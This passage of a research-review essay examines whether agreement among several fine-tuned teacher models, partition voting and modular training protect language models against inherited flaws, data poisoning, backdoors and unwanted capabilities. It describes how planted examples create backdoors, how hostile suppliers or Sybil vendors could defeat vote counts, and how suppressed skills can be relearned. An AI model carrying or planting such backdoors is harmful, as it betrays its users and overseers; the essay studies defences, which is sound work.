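| Average of the four predictions | 9% |
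| Minimum rule | 2.8% |
| Base-relative minimum rule | 30% |
| Base-relative quorum of three | 2% |

The base-relative minimum rule restores the flaw in full because not all the teachers share the correction. It blocked the bad medical advice for the same reason, since only three of the four teachers shared it. A quorum of three keeps the correction but no longer blocks the bad advice. Because the minimum rule preserves the base model's behavior, good or bad, a company has to test the base model on the subject before choosing a rule.

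### What more diversity buys

The simplest way to vary a model is to train it again with a different random seed, which changes the order of the examples or the random choices made in training. This adds very little independence. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that the prompts that defeat a model's safety training correlate at 0.984 between two models that differ only in their post-training seed, at 0.811 between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and at 0.779 when the pretraining data also differ. Fine-tuned variants of one base model all share its pretraining run, so they lack the variation that lowered the correlation most.

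Running copies of one model, with no further training, buys little either. In simulated prediction markets, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents that used the same model. The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that *n* correlated ones are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

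When their forecasts are averaged, ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more agents could not raise that number above 1/0.68, or about 1.5. This calculation doesn't directly give the error rate of a unanimity rule. Still, the market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

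Changing the training method seems to help more. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studied which questions models change their answers to when a user pushes back. These questions differed between models that started from the same pretrained model but were post-trained differently. A late checkpoint from a model's own training predicted them well, a model post-trained differently predicted them far less well, and the pretrained model was generally the worst predictor. The pretrained model did better at predicting them for models trained from it by reinforcement learning alone.

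This finding may not carry over to consensus fine-tuning on variants of one base, which usually starts later in training. In the medical experiments, every teacher started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished assistant, and had only a short round of further training. That starting point is more like the late checkpoint, which predicted the finished model's weaknesses well. Vendors could vary the training method as well as the examples, but the published consensus experiments all used ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

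Fine-tuning each model on different data works well against habits that one vendor introduced, but it does not address flaws in the base model. It also may not be enough when the datasets are similar and change the models in the same way.

### One base model or several

Starting from several base models would reduce the inherited flaws, but also the overlap that consensus needs. That overlap was already low between the language models that Vyas and colleagues trained from scratch. Models from different developers also usually split text into tokens differently, so the token rules can't compare their predictions directly. Averaging weights is impossible if the architectures differ.

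Whole-answer consensus can still work, but it would probably abstain even more often than it did with teachers from a common base. For questions with short, checkable answers, software can compare the final answers, as in *LLMs as a Jury*. The models in that paper came from different families and still shared many mistakes on difficult science questions, so separate bases reduce shared mistakes but don't guarantee that the models err independently.

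| | One common base | Several different bases |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws from the base | In every teacher | Shared only where the bases have the same flaw |
| Overlap on ordinary text | High | Lower, so more abstention |
| Token rules and weight merging | Possible | Usually impossible without changes |
| Hidden traits passing from teacher to student | Possible | Less likely |

The last row suggests a compromise. Subliminal learning seems to require a closely matched teacher and student, so a company could fine-tune all its teachers from one base and train the student from another. The teachers would keep their overlap when writing the training answers, and hidden traits would be less likely to reach the student. The student would still learn visible mistakes in the answers, and it would also have the flaws of its own base. Narang and colleagues always trained the student from the same base as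 the teachers, so their results don't show how well this would work.

### Measuring independence

The number of vendors or developers is a poor guide to how independent the models are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers or model families can overstate diversity, and that an audit should estimate how the models' behaviour is related and check the estimate against actual failures. A company with several teachers can do a simple version of this by repeating Knight and Leveson's comparison. The company gives every teacher the same test prompts and checks whether two teachers fail on the same prompt more often than the product of their failure rates predicts. With 300 prompts and a 10% failure rate for each teacher, it should expect about 3 joint failures if the failures are independent and about 16 if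 their correlation is 0.5.

The test becomes impractical for rare flaws. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the very high reliability life-critical software needs. Even to show with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below the 0.0001 in the opening example, a company would need about 30,000 independent test prompts without a joint failure. It would also have to recognise joint failures, which is hardest for the unforeseen flaws that consensus is supposed to remove.

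## How far does agreement protect against deliberate poisoning?

Separately made datasets can share a flaw by accident, but an attacker can also plant one. How well agreement protects against this depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who slips a few bad examples into a large dataset is a much weaker attacker than a supplier that writes every example it delivers.

### One poisoned example, one vote

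Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, prove a guarantee for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Their method has three steps:

1. Split the training data into *k* shards, with each example in exactly one shard.
2. Train one model on each shard.
3. Give a new input to all *k* models and return the label with the most votes.

A hash function, a fixed formula that turns an example into a number, assigns each example to a shard. The number depends only on the example, so adding or removing one example doesn't move the others. Each insertion or deletion therefore changes only one shard and at most one vote.

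Suppose the winning label has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*. The worst a corrupted model can do is switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After *r* switches the vote is *a* − *r* to *b* + *r*, so the winner is still ahead if

*a* − *b* > 2*r*.

If 51 models vote 39 to 12, a gap of 27, then 13 poisoned examples can at worst make the vote 26 to 25, and a fourteenth could reverse it. The label therefore has a certificate of 13, meaning that up to 13 insertions or deletions cannot change it. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, and the two versions may belong to different shards, so the same vote is certified against only six alterations.

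The company can calculate the certificate without a clean dataset. The theorem applies to any two datasets that differ by at most *r* examples, and one of them can be the data the company has. If those data include no more than 13 planted examples, models trained without those examples would have chosen the same label, though that label may still be wrong.

The same reasoning applies to an input that contains a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) includes backdoors among the attacks these methods cover, assuming that the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data. But each certificate covers a single input, so a wide margin on an ordinary input is no evidence of a wide margin on the same input with the trigger added.

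### What small shards cost

A vote among *k* models can never withstand more than *k*/2 poisoned examples, so stronger protection needs more models, each trained on less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. The last column gives the largest number of training-set insertions or deletions that at least half of the test images withstood while keeping the correct label.

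| Dataset | Models | Examples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

On the harder task, going from 50 models to 250 raised the theoretical maximum certificate from 25 to 125 but lowered the median from 9 to 5, because the models were weaker and split their votes. With 1,000 models, the vote was wrong on more than half the images even without an attack.

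If a model needs *n* examples to learn a task, a dataset of *N* examples is enough to train about *N*/*n* models, which can withstand at most about *N*/(2*n*) poisoned examples. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by using each example in several models. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, there may not be much more to gain this way, because partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

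A learner that needs fewer examples would help more. Levine and Feizi also tested a variant for attackers who can change labels but not images. All the models shared features learned from the full set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and for the median image it was guaranteed to stay the same after 392 label changes. Fine-tuning from a common base model gives each shard's model a similar head start. In both cases the guarantee doesn't cover the shared part, so poison in the base model's pretraining data can affect every voter.

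### Teachers that vote on a student's labels

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) used a similar partition to protect privacy. Its method, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), trains teacher models on separate parts of a sensitive dataset, such as medical records. The teachers vote on labels for public examples, and a student model learns from those labels. The developer releases only the student.

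When two labels are within one vote of each other, a single private record could decide the result. PATE therefore adds random noise to each vote count before choosing the largest. On MNIST, 250 teachers averaged 83.9% accuracy individually, and their noisy vote was right 93.2% of the time. A student model trained on 100 of these labels and a larger set of unlabelled images reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 99.2% for a model trained on all the private data.

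The noise provides a guarantee called differential privacy. For any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example, and any set of outcomes *S*,

P(*S* | *D*) ≤ e^ε × P(*S* | *D*′) + δ.

For the MNIST student, ε was 2.04 and δ was 10⁻⁵, so one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 7.7, apart from the tiny δ. This limit holds for a planted example as well as a private one. But it generally grows exponentially with the number of examples, so it offers little protection against hundreds of planted examples.

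In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) describe a later version that gives the student a label only if the leading vote count passes a noisy threshold. They tested it with 5,000 teachers on images of 150 symbols, where at least 10% of the training labels were wrong. About 1,200 of 12,000 queries went unanswered. The student was 75.5% accurate, compared with 72.4% under the earlier rule, and ε was less than half as large. Abstaining improved both accuracy and privacy because teachers who disagree are more likely to be wrong.

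PATE suggests how a voting certificate might extend to a student. Suppose the prompts are public, and every label the student learns from has a certificate of at least 13. Thirteen poisoned examples then can't change any of its labels. If the training procedure has no randomness, it will produce exactly the same student as it would without the poison, so those examples can't have planted a backdoor. This argument fails if the vote on even one label is too close to give a certificate of 13. Discarding such labels doesn't fully solve the problem, because the attacker may be able to influence which ones the company discards.

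Consensus distillation is further from such a guarantee, because a hostile supplier's prompts stay in the student's training set.

### Certificates for generated text

Generated text is harder to certify than a label, because changing one token changes the context for every later token, and many changes are harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes stability (an attacker can't change any token) from validity (an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output). If someone asks how to clean a kitchen, changing the first word of the answer from "You" to "To" is harmless, but recommending a mix of bleach and ammonia is dangerous.

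Targeted Partition Aggregation calculates how many votes an attacker has to change to make a chosen token win. Suppose 51 models vote on the first word of an answer, with 20 for "You", 19 for "To" and 12 for "For". One changed vote is enough to replace "You" with "To". A word with no votes is much harder to promote, because the attacker has to take votes from both leading words. After 13 changes, "You", "To" and the new word are tied at 13 votes each, and the fourteenth puts the new word ahead.

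With voting, the certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate of any token in it. The poisoned examples corrupt the same few models at every position, so a longer answer doesn't by itself loosen the limit. This is an advantage over the minimum rule, whose factors multiply from one token to the next. But one closely contested token can leave a whole passage with almost no stability.

The best results are for tool calls, the short structured commands that an AI agent sends to other software. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards and fine-tuned a separate adapter for a one-billion-parameter model on each. To make the system produce a different valid call in the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, just below the theoretical maximum of 250.

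The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The certificate protects wrong calls as well as right ones, so it does not guarantee accuracy. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds, versus 0.3 seconds for one model, though enough parallel hardware could remove the delay. Training only the last three layers made the system about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

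Longer answers are much less secure. With 20 models trained on human preference data, plain voting with OLMo-1B certified the stability of only the first 6.1 tokens on average against one poisoned example, and half a token against nine. It certified validity for an average of 20.8 tokens against one poisoned example and 9.2 against nine.

Voting can work better in practice than its certificate guarantees. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with attacks meant to insert particular names or topics into answers. The attack that worked best on a single model succeeded 48.9% of the time, but only 5.7% of the time against the 20-model vote. That much poison would almost certainly have affected every shard, so the certificate doesn't guarantee this result.

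### Why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

Adding clean data does not necessarily make poison harmless. Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents created a backdoor about equally well in their smallest and largest models, although the documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest and 0.00016% for the largest. A hundred documents were not enough at any model size they tested. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

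A supplier's promise that less than 0.1% of its data is bad is therefore not very reassuring, because it would allow almost 1,000 bad examples in a dataset of a million. The limit in a partition certificate is already a number of examples instead of a percentage, but it depends on the number of models. With 500 shards, the maximum is 250 poisoned examples regardless of dataset size, which is 0.5% of 50,000 examples or 0.005% of 5 million.

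These results also suggest why voting can outperform its certificate. The certificate assumes that one poisoned example is enough to corrupt a model. But if 250 poisoned examples are spread evenly over 50 shards, each model trains on only five, which may be too few to corrupt it.

The threshold of 250 may not be universal, because more complex backdoors may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not examine whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training, though further training on clean data gradually weakened one of them.

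### When a whole source is hostile

Random shards protect poorly against a hostile supplier. If one of four equal vendors corrupts everything it delivers, a quarter of the data is bad, and all 51 shards will contain some of it. Narang and colleagues point out that, for partition methods in general, a limit on the number of poisoned examples does not describe a source that can corrupt all the data it supplies.

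Training one model per vendor confines the hostile vendor to one vote, but makes the system more vulnerable to scattered poison.

| Attack | 51 random shards | One model for each of four vendors |
|---|---|---|
| 13 bad examples spread across all four vendors' data | At most 13 of 51 votes | Possibly all four votes |
| One vendor corrupts all its data | Possibly all 51 votes | One of four votes |

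A company could combine the two by splitting each vendor's data into shards, taking a majority vote within each vendor, and then comparing the results across vendors. An attacker would have to corrupt many shards from several vendors, but each shard would be small, which would reduce accuracy.

Voting among vendors also requires an honest majority. To withstand *r* hostile sources, a company needs at least 2*r* + 1 sources in total, even if the honest ones agree perfectly. With four vendors, it can therefore withstand only one hostile source.

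Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, avoid this requirement by using a small set of trusted examples. They compare each source with the trusted set by looking for the predictor whose average error differs most between the two. The size of that difference is the source's discrepancy, *d*ᵢ. The learner then chooses weights αᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

Σᵢ αᵢ*d*ᵢ + λ√(Σᵢ αᵢ²/*m*ᵢ),

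where *m*ᵢ is the number of examples from source *i*. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted set. The second spreads the weight according to how much data each source provides, and λ sets the balance between the two. Finally, the learner trains one model on the weighted data.

This method makes no assumption about how many sources are bad, so it could in principle favour one honest vendor over three hostile ones. Konstantinov and Lampert report that it did better than training on all the data or on the trusted set alone, for every kind and amount of corruption they tried.

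A trusted set can expose a source that is mostly bad, but it should be much weaker against a small backdoor, which may need only a few hundred examples. If a source matches the trusted data except for a fraction *p* of its examples, its true discrepancy is at most *p* times the largest possible error. With 250 poisoned examples among 100,000, that limit is 0.25% of the largest possible error, a discrepancy that ordinary sampling noise could easily hide.

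### One attacker posing as several suppliers

An attacker can also defeat a count of sources by posing as several, which is called a Sybil attack. Suppose three of a company's four vendors are secretly the same actor. No quorum can then both keep out a flaw and guarantee that the useful skill survives. If the quorum is three or lower, the three can pass a flaw by all teaching it. If it is four, any one of them can block the skill by leaving it out.

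Methods that don't count sources avoid this particular problem. Random shards limit the number of bad examples, whoever supplied them. In Konstantinov and Lampert's formula, dividing one dataset equally among ten names changes nothing except that smaller datasets are noisier to measure.

For a count of sources to mean anything, checks on provenance would have to establish several facts:

- **Control.** Different people own and direct the vendors, including any resellers or parent companies.
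- **Authorship.** Different people wrote the examples. Two honest companies may hire the same contractor, whom an attacker could infiltrate.
- **Tools and material.** The vendors did not rely on the same AI model or the same source texts.
- **Custody.** No single person could alter several datasets between their creation and their delivery.

Separate company names and contracts don't establish any of these. Near-identical passages in two datasets can reveal a common origin, but an attacker can reword the text, so a lack of overlap is only weak evidence of separate origins. Narang and colleagues assume that we know which vendor supplied each example, which is easier to determine than whether the vendors are really separate.

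### Attackers who know the rule

The partition certificates hold even against an attacker who knows the method, because the proofs cover any vote a corrupted model could cast. The risk limit for consensus sampling also holds when hostile models collude. Weight merging has no comparable guarantee. Averaging removed many ordinary backdoors in experiments, but attackers can design backdoors to survive merging.

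The token-level rules also lack such a guarantee. In the threat model of Narang and colleagues, a hostile source knows the task, the base model and the skill the company wants, but the consensus rule is not listed among the things it knows. They did not design the flaws in their experiments to defeat that rule, so the token-level rules remain untested against sources that adapt to them. One reason for concern is that the minimum rule can amplify an unwanted token when one teacher is confident enough. Majority voting would limit that teacher to one vote however confident it was, but would also remove the protection that let one benign teacher block bad advice from three others.

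## Can agreement be used to choose which capabilities a model has?

Some developers would like to assemble a model from parts, with a module for medicine, another for law, and none for virology unless the user needs it. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes a similar aim of composing, reusing and extending capabilities that separate models have learned. This requires combining everything the modules can do, but a consensus rule keeps only what they share.

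### Union against intersection

Suppose a company fine-tunes one copy of a base model on medical data and another on legal data. On some medical question, the base model gives the right continuation a probability of 20%. The medical teacher gives it 90%, and the legal teacher, which learned no medicine, still gives it 20%. The base-relative minimum rule returns 20%, because only one teacher's probability differs from the base model's. The same happens on a legal question with the teachers' roles swapped, so the rule keeps neither speciality.

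The minimum rule preserves part of the medical skill. If "right" and "wrong" are the only two possible continuations, their raw scores are 20% and 10%, so the right one gets 67% after normalization. The skill survives only through the same effect that lets a confident teacher's private habit survive.

Researchers who train one student on several specialists face the same conflict, but they want to preserve the specialists' individual strengths. *Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026) describes "consensus collapse", in which averaging the teachers can suppress a specialist's advantage if that advantage lies in a few local decisions. To prevent this, it adds a second training signal that passes on the best teacher's token preferences when that teacher scores clearly higher than the next best. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a rule that follows all the teachers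 where they agree on whether the student should raise or lower a token's probability. Where they conflict, the rule follows the teacher for the relevant subject, provided no other teacher opposes the change by more than a small tolerance.

Both remedies need outside information about which teacher to trust on which example. They can also pass on a backdoor that only one teacher has, as can merging methods that preserve separate skills.

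### Several sources for every skill

On paper, the conflict goes away if the company counts support within each skill:

1. For each skill, buy datasets from several independent vendors and fine-tune one teacher on each.
2. Apply consensus within each group and distil the result into one student per skill.
3. Combine the students into a single model that keeps what each of them learned.

The second step takes an intersection among models with the same purpose, and the third takes a union among models with different purposes. Narang and colleagues tested the second step on one group at a time, but the whole design is a proposal that nobody appears to have published a test of.

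Applying a quorum to a single pool of teachers can weaken a skill that only some of them have. With four medical and four legal teachers, each skill has a support of four, so a quorum of four satisfies the usual condition if no flaw has a support above three. But on the medical question above, the fourth-largest probability is 90% for the right continuation and 80% for the wrong one, because the four legal teachers still favour the wrong one. After normalizing, the right continuation has only 53%, whereas consensus among the medical teachers alone would have kept it at 90%.

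Grouping requires training many models. With *K* skills and *n* vendors for each, the company trains *K* × *n* teachers and *K* students, plus one more model if it combines the students by distillation. Five skills with four vendors each take 25 or 26 models, compared with five for unfiltered specialists. Finding twenty datasets from independent sources is probably harder than training the adapters.

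The support margin also has to hold in every group, because a union keeps everything in each module. Suppose each group independently has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that enough of its vendors share for it to be kept. With five groups, the chance that at least one such flaw reaches the combined model is 23%.

### Putting the modules together

Averaging weights works poorly for the third step, for the same reason that it helped remove private flaws. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) continued pretraining separate copies of a public 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and educational text, then compared ways of combining the results. Its own method, also called FlexOlmo, keeps the specialists as separate parts inside one larger model.

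| | Mathematics score | Code score |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Specialist in that subject | 50.4 | 22.4 |
| Average of the weights | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| FlexOlmo | 50.7 | 17.3 |

The average kept 22% of the specialist's gain in mathematics and 34% of its gain in code, which is close to what we would expect from dividing each private change by the number of models, three or four. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) also reports that a uniform average recovers only part of the specialists' gains. It uses the average as a starting point for further distillation, because the averaged model's predictions overlap more with those of its teachers.

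Combining fine-tuned models sometimes works, and can produce abilities that none of the parts had. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which merging a model fine-tuned on a language with one fine-tuned on a task produced a model that could do the task in that language. *LoRA Soups* (2024) reports that a model combining a mathematics adapter with a code adapter solved new problems that required both skills, but leaves combinations of more than two skills to future work. In the larger version of FlexOlmo, which has seven specialists, no specialist beat the public model's score of 68.7 on a group of nine multiple-choice tests, but the combined model scored 70.8.

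Combining modules can produce new abilities. These may be useful, but they also mean that filtering every module does not guarantee that the combined model lacks unwanted abilities. A module that knows chemistry and a module that plans long projects may each pass every test, yet together they can plan a chemistry project. A consensus rule applied within either group of models could not have caught this ability, because neither group had it.

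Small flaws can also add up. Suppose the base model gives a harmful reply with log-odds of −6, a probability of 0.25%, and each of five filtered modules still raises the log-odds by 2. Each module alone would then give the reply 1.8% of the time, or once or twice in a test of 80 answers. If the company adds the five weight changes together and their effects on the log-odds also add, the log-odds reach +4, a probability of 98%.

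The number of combinations to test doubles with each added module, from 32 for five modules to 1,024 for ten. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues also warn that thorough testing for dangerous capabilities is expensive and imperfect, and that it would be hard to require it of scattered and perhaps anonymous developers who share modules. They call the composition of expert-level models highly speculative. FlexOlmo has since shown that composition can work at 7 billion parameters per specialist, which is still small.

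The company could instead combine the modules first and filter afterwards. With four vendors per skill, it would build four complete models, each from one medical module, one legal module and so on, and apply consensus to them. A guarantee such as the risk limit for consensus sampling would then cover the answers that users receive. But one bad module contaminates a complete model, so if each module is clean with probability 90%, a model built from five is clean with probability 59%. A dangerous ability that comes from combining two wanted skills would still pass the filter, because all four models would have it.

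### Suppressing a behaviour and removing a capability

Consensus filters only what fine-tuning added, so the student keeps the base model's capabilities, including unwanted ones. Agreement can also hide them. If every vendor's data teach models to decline questions about nerve agents, the student will decline them too, but what the base model learned about nerve agents during pretraining is probably still in the student's weights.

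*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can retain much of a capability that its outputs no longer reveal. The researchers trained a model of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same size on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave nearly identical predictions in both languages. The bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean, but when both models were fine-tuned on Korean text, it relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The same pattern appeared when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division.

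The consensus student is in the same position as the bilingual imitator. Even if the consensus rule were perfect, anyone able to fine-tune the student could easily recover the base model's capabilities.

Starting the student from random weights would avoid this and also remove the condition that subliminal learning seems to need. Lee and colleagues tested this with ordinary unlearning methods, which train a model to do badly on chosen examples. Distilling the resulting model into a randomly initialised student made the unwanted skill much harder to recover, in some cases nearly as hard as if the training data had never included it. But a randomly initialised student has to learn everything from its teacher, so this takes an amount of text closer to that used in pretraining than to the few thousand answers used in consensus distillation.

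Their cheaper version damages the suppressed model only partly before repairing it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβ*N*,

where θ is the suppressed model's weights, *N* is random noise, β scales the noise, and α sets how much of the old model the noise replaces. A higher α gives more robust removal and needs more training to repair. At its strongest setting in the language and arithmetic tests, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computation.

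The results were weaker on a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, with questions about biology and hacking as a proxy for weapons knowledge. The method slowed relearning, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by nearly five points on average, and some other methods struck a similar balance between slowing relearning and preserving general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as pretraining used.

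Refusing harmful requests is itself a behaviour laid over a capability, and further fine-tuning can wear it away even when the new data are harmless. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, restore it by mixing the fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it came from:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λθ_tuned.

This was tested on three model families and four tasks: reasoning, medical dialogue, programming and calling software tools. In every case, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that the models complied with. Merging often brought that share close to its original level while keeping, and sometimes increasing, the gain on the task.

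There is no agreement to test here, because there is only one fine-tuned model. The formula shrinks the new skill and the damage to safety by the same factor, λ, so it helps only if some value of λ is small enough to restore the refusals and large enough to keep the skill. The experiments suggest that such a value often exists when the training data is harmless. Farn and colleagues did not test harmful training data or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). They also note that the merged model may inherit unsafe behaviour from the earlier model.

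### Subtracting what the models agree on

Agreement can also help identify what to remove. Kim, Han and Choe (2024), in *NegMerge*, build on a method that fine-tunes a model on the knowledge to be forgotten, computes the change in its weights, and subtracts that change from the original. The result depends heavily on training settings such as the learning rate, so developers usually train many versions and keep the best. NegMerge uses all of them:

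1. Fine-tune 10 to 30 copies of the model on the examples to be forgotten, each with different settings.
2. For every weight, check whether all the copies moved it in the same direction. If they did, average the changes. If not, set the change to zero.
3. Multiply the result by a constant and subtract it from the original weights.

Here is the calculation for three copies and four weights, with a constant of 1.

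| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Change in copy 1 | +0.04 | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Change in copy 2 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change in copy 3 | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Agreed change | +0.04 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| After subtraction | 0.46 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

Subtracting the plain average would also have moved the second weight to −0.18 and the third to 0.09, although the copies disagreed about both.

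Kim, Han and Choe tested this on CLIP, a model that links images with text, by making it forget eight image-recognition datasets one at a time. They allowed accuracy on ImageNet, a general image collection, to fall by at most 5% of its original value. With this approach, average accuracy on the datasets to be forgotten fell from 48.1% to 20.8%, compared with 22.5% for plain averaging, 23.6% for the best single copy, and 26.2% for TIES, whose sign vote depends on the total size of the changes.

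The gain over plain averaging is modest, but another test supports the reasoning behind the method. On a dataset of car models, subtracting only the agreed changes left accuracy at 27.4%, compared with 40.2% for subtracting only the disputed ones. The copies also agree far more often than chance would predict. If signs were random, ten copies would agree on one weight in 512, or about 0.2%. On the car dataset they agreed on about 15%, and thirty copies still agreed on about 10%.

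In another experiment, the researchers added the agreed changes instead of subtracting them. This comes closest to testing filtering a skill before composing it.

| | Accuracy on cars | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.6% | 66.7% |
| Plain average added | 87.2% | 55.3% |
| Agreed changes added | 87.1% | 61.7% |

The filter kept the new skill and about halved the damage to the old one. On a dataset of textures, it lowered the score on the new skill by nearly three points but reduced the loss on ImageNet by ten points. All the copies had trained on the same examples, though, so the filter could remove only what varied with the training settings. It would have kept a flaw in the examples, because every copy would have learned it.

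NegMerge also requires examples of what the model should forget, so a person has to choose the capability first. Kim, Han and Choe say the method still lacks a theoretical justification. Low accuracy after subtraction is only weak evidence of removal, since Lee and colleagues' bilingual model appeared to have forgotten just as much but recovered quickly.

### Modules that can be left out

A developer who plans ahead can keep each capability in its own part of the model. FlexOlmo does this for organisations that want to contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each owner receives the public model and adds a second copy of its feedforward layers, which hold more than half of a typical model's weights. The owner trains only this copy, called an expert, and a short list of numbers that a router uses to decide which tokens to send to it. Because every expert is trained alongside the same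 frozen public model, the experts can later work together. Without this shared frozen model during training, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

Leaving out an expert removes the weights trained on its owner's data. When Shi and colleagues left out the news expert, performance on news writing fell and other tasks hardly changed. But the public model, whose training data excluded the news set, already scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full combination. Like consensus, leaving out an expert removes what the expert added but leaves whatever the public model can do.

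Each expert also comes from one owner, so nothing checks it against a second source while it is in use. A hostile owner could put a backdoor in an expert, and no one would know to leave that expert out until someone found the backdoor.

### Confining a capability during pretraining

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that works on the base model itself by controlling which weights each training example may change. If only a chosen region of the network learns from virology papers, the developer can delete that region afterwards.

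*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses three training rules. Examples labelled "forget" update only the chosen region. Examples labelled "retain" pass through the network with that region switched off, so the rest learns to work without it. Examples without a clear label train the whole network as usual. The third rule matters because labels are never perfect. Once the region has begun to specialise, unlabelled examples of the unwanted subject mostly update that region too, whereas when a data filter misses an example, the whole model learns from it.

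Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and deleted the region that had learned biology. The model then performed worse on biology than models trained on filtered data with the same general performance. Restoring biology performance to the baseline took fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology, about the same as after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU, one of the unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues also tested. The method required about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

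*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several removable modules, making the method a direct alternative to the design with several sources per skill. The largest models in the paper have 5 billion parameters. The paper measures a capability by its compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts a given kind of text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training.

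In a test on children's stories with four removable topics, the retained topics had an average ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. One removed topic had a ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.65 with filtering. Both ratios for the removed topic are far from zero, presumably because a model can predict much of a story on an unfamiliar topic from what it knows about other stories, so removing a module, like filtering, takes away only what the model can't learn from the remaining data.

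A second experiment used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run again gave results close to those of separate filtered models, and covering five combinations of capabilities this way took a fifth as much training. Knowledge of the removed subjects was also harder to recover than after unlearning. The attacker in that test had only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning data, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the capability even from a filtered model.

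| Method | What the developer has to supply | A capability already in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus distillation | Several independent sources for each skill | Stays |
| NegMerge | Examples of what to forget | Becomes weaker, perhaps only on the surface |
| FlexOlmo | A separate dataset for each module | Stays |
| Gradient routing | Labels for some of the pretraining data, and a new pretraining run | Removable if the developer isolated it from the start |

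Only consensus distillation works without a description of the unwanted behaviour, and only gradient routing gives deep control over what a model learns in pretraining. A developer could in principle use both, isolating virology with gradient routing and using consensus to filter the answers that later teach the model medical skills. Two modules together might still do something dangerous that neither can do alone. Roland and colleagues found that switching on several modules at once did not reduce performance, but that finding is little evidence about this risk.
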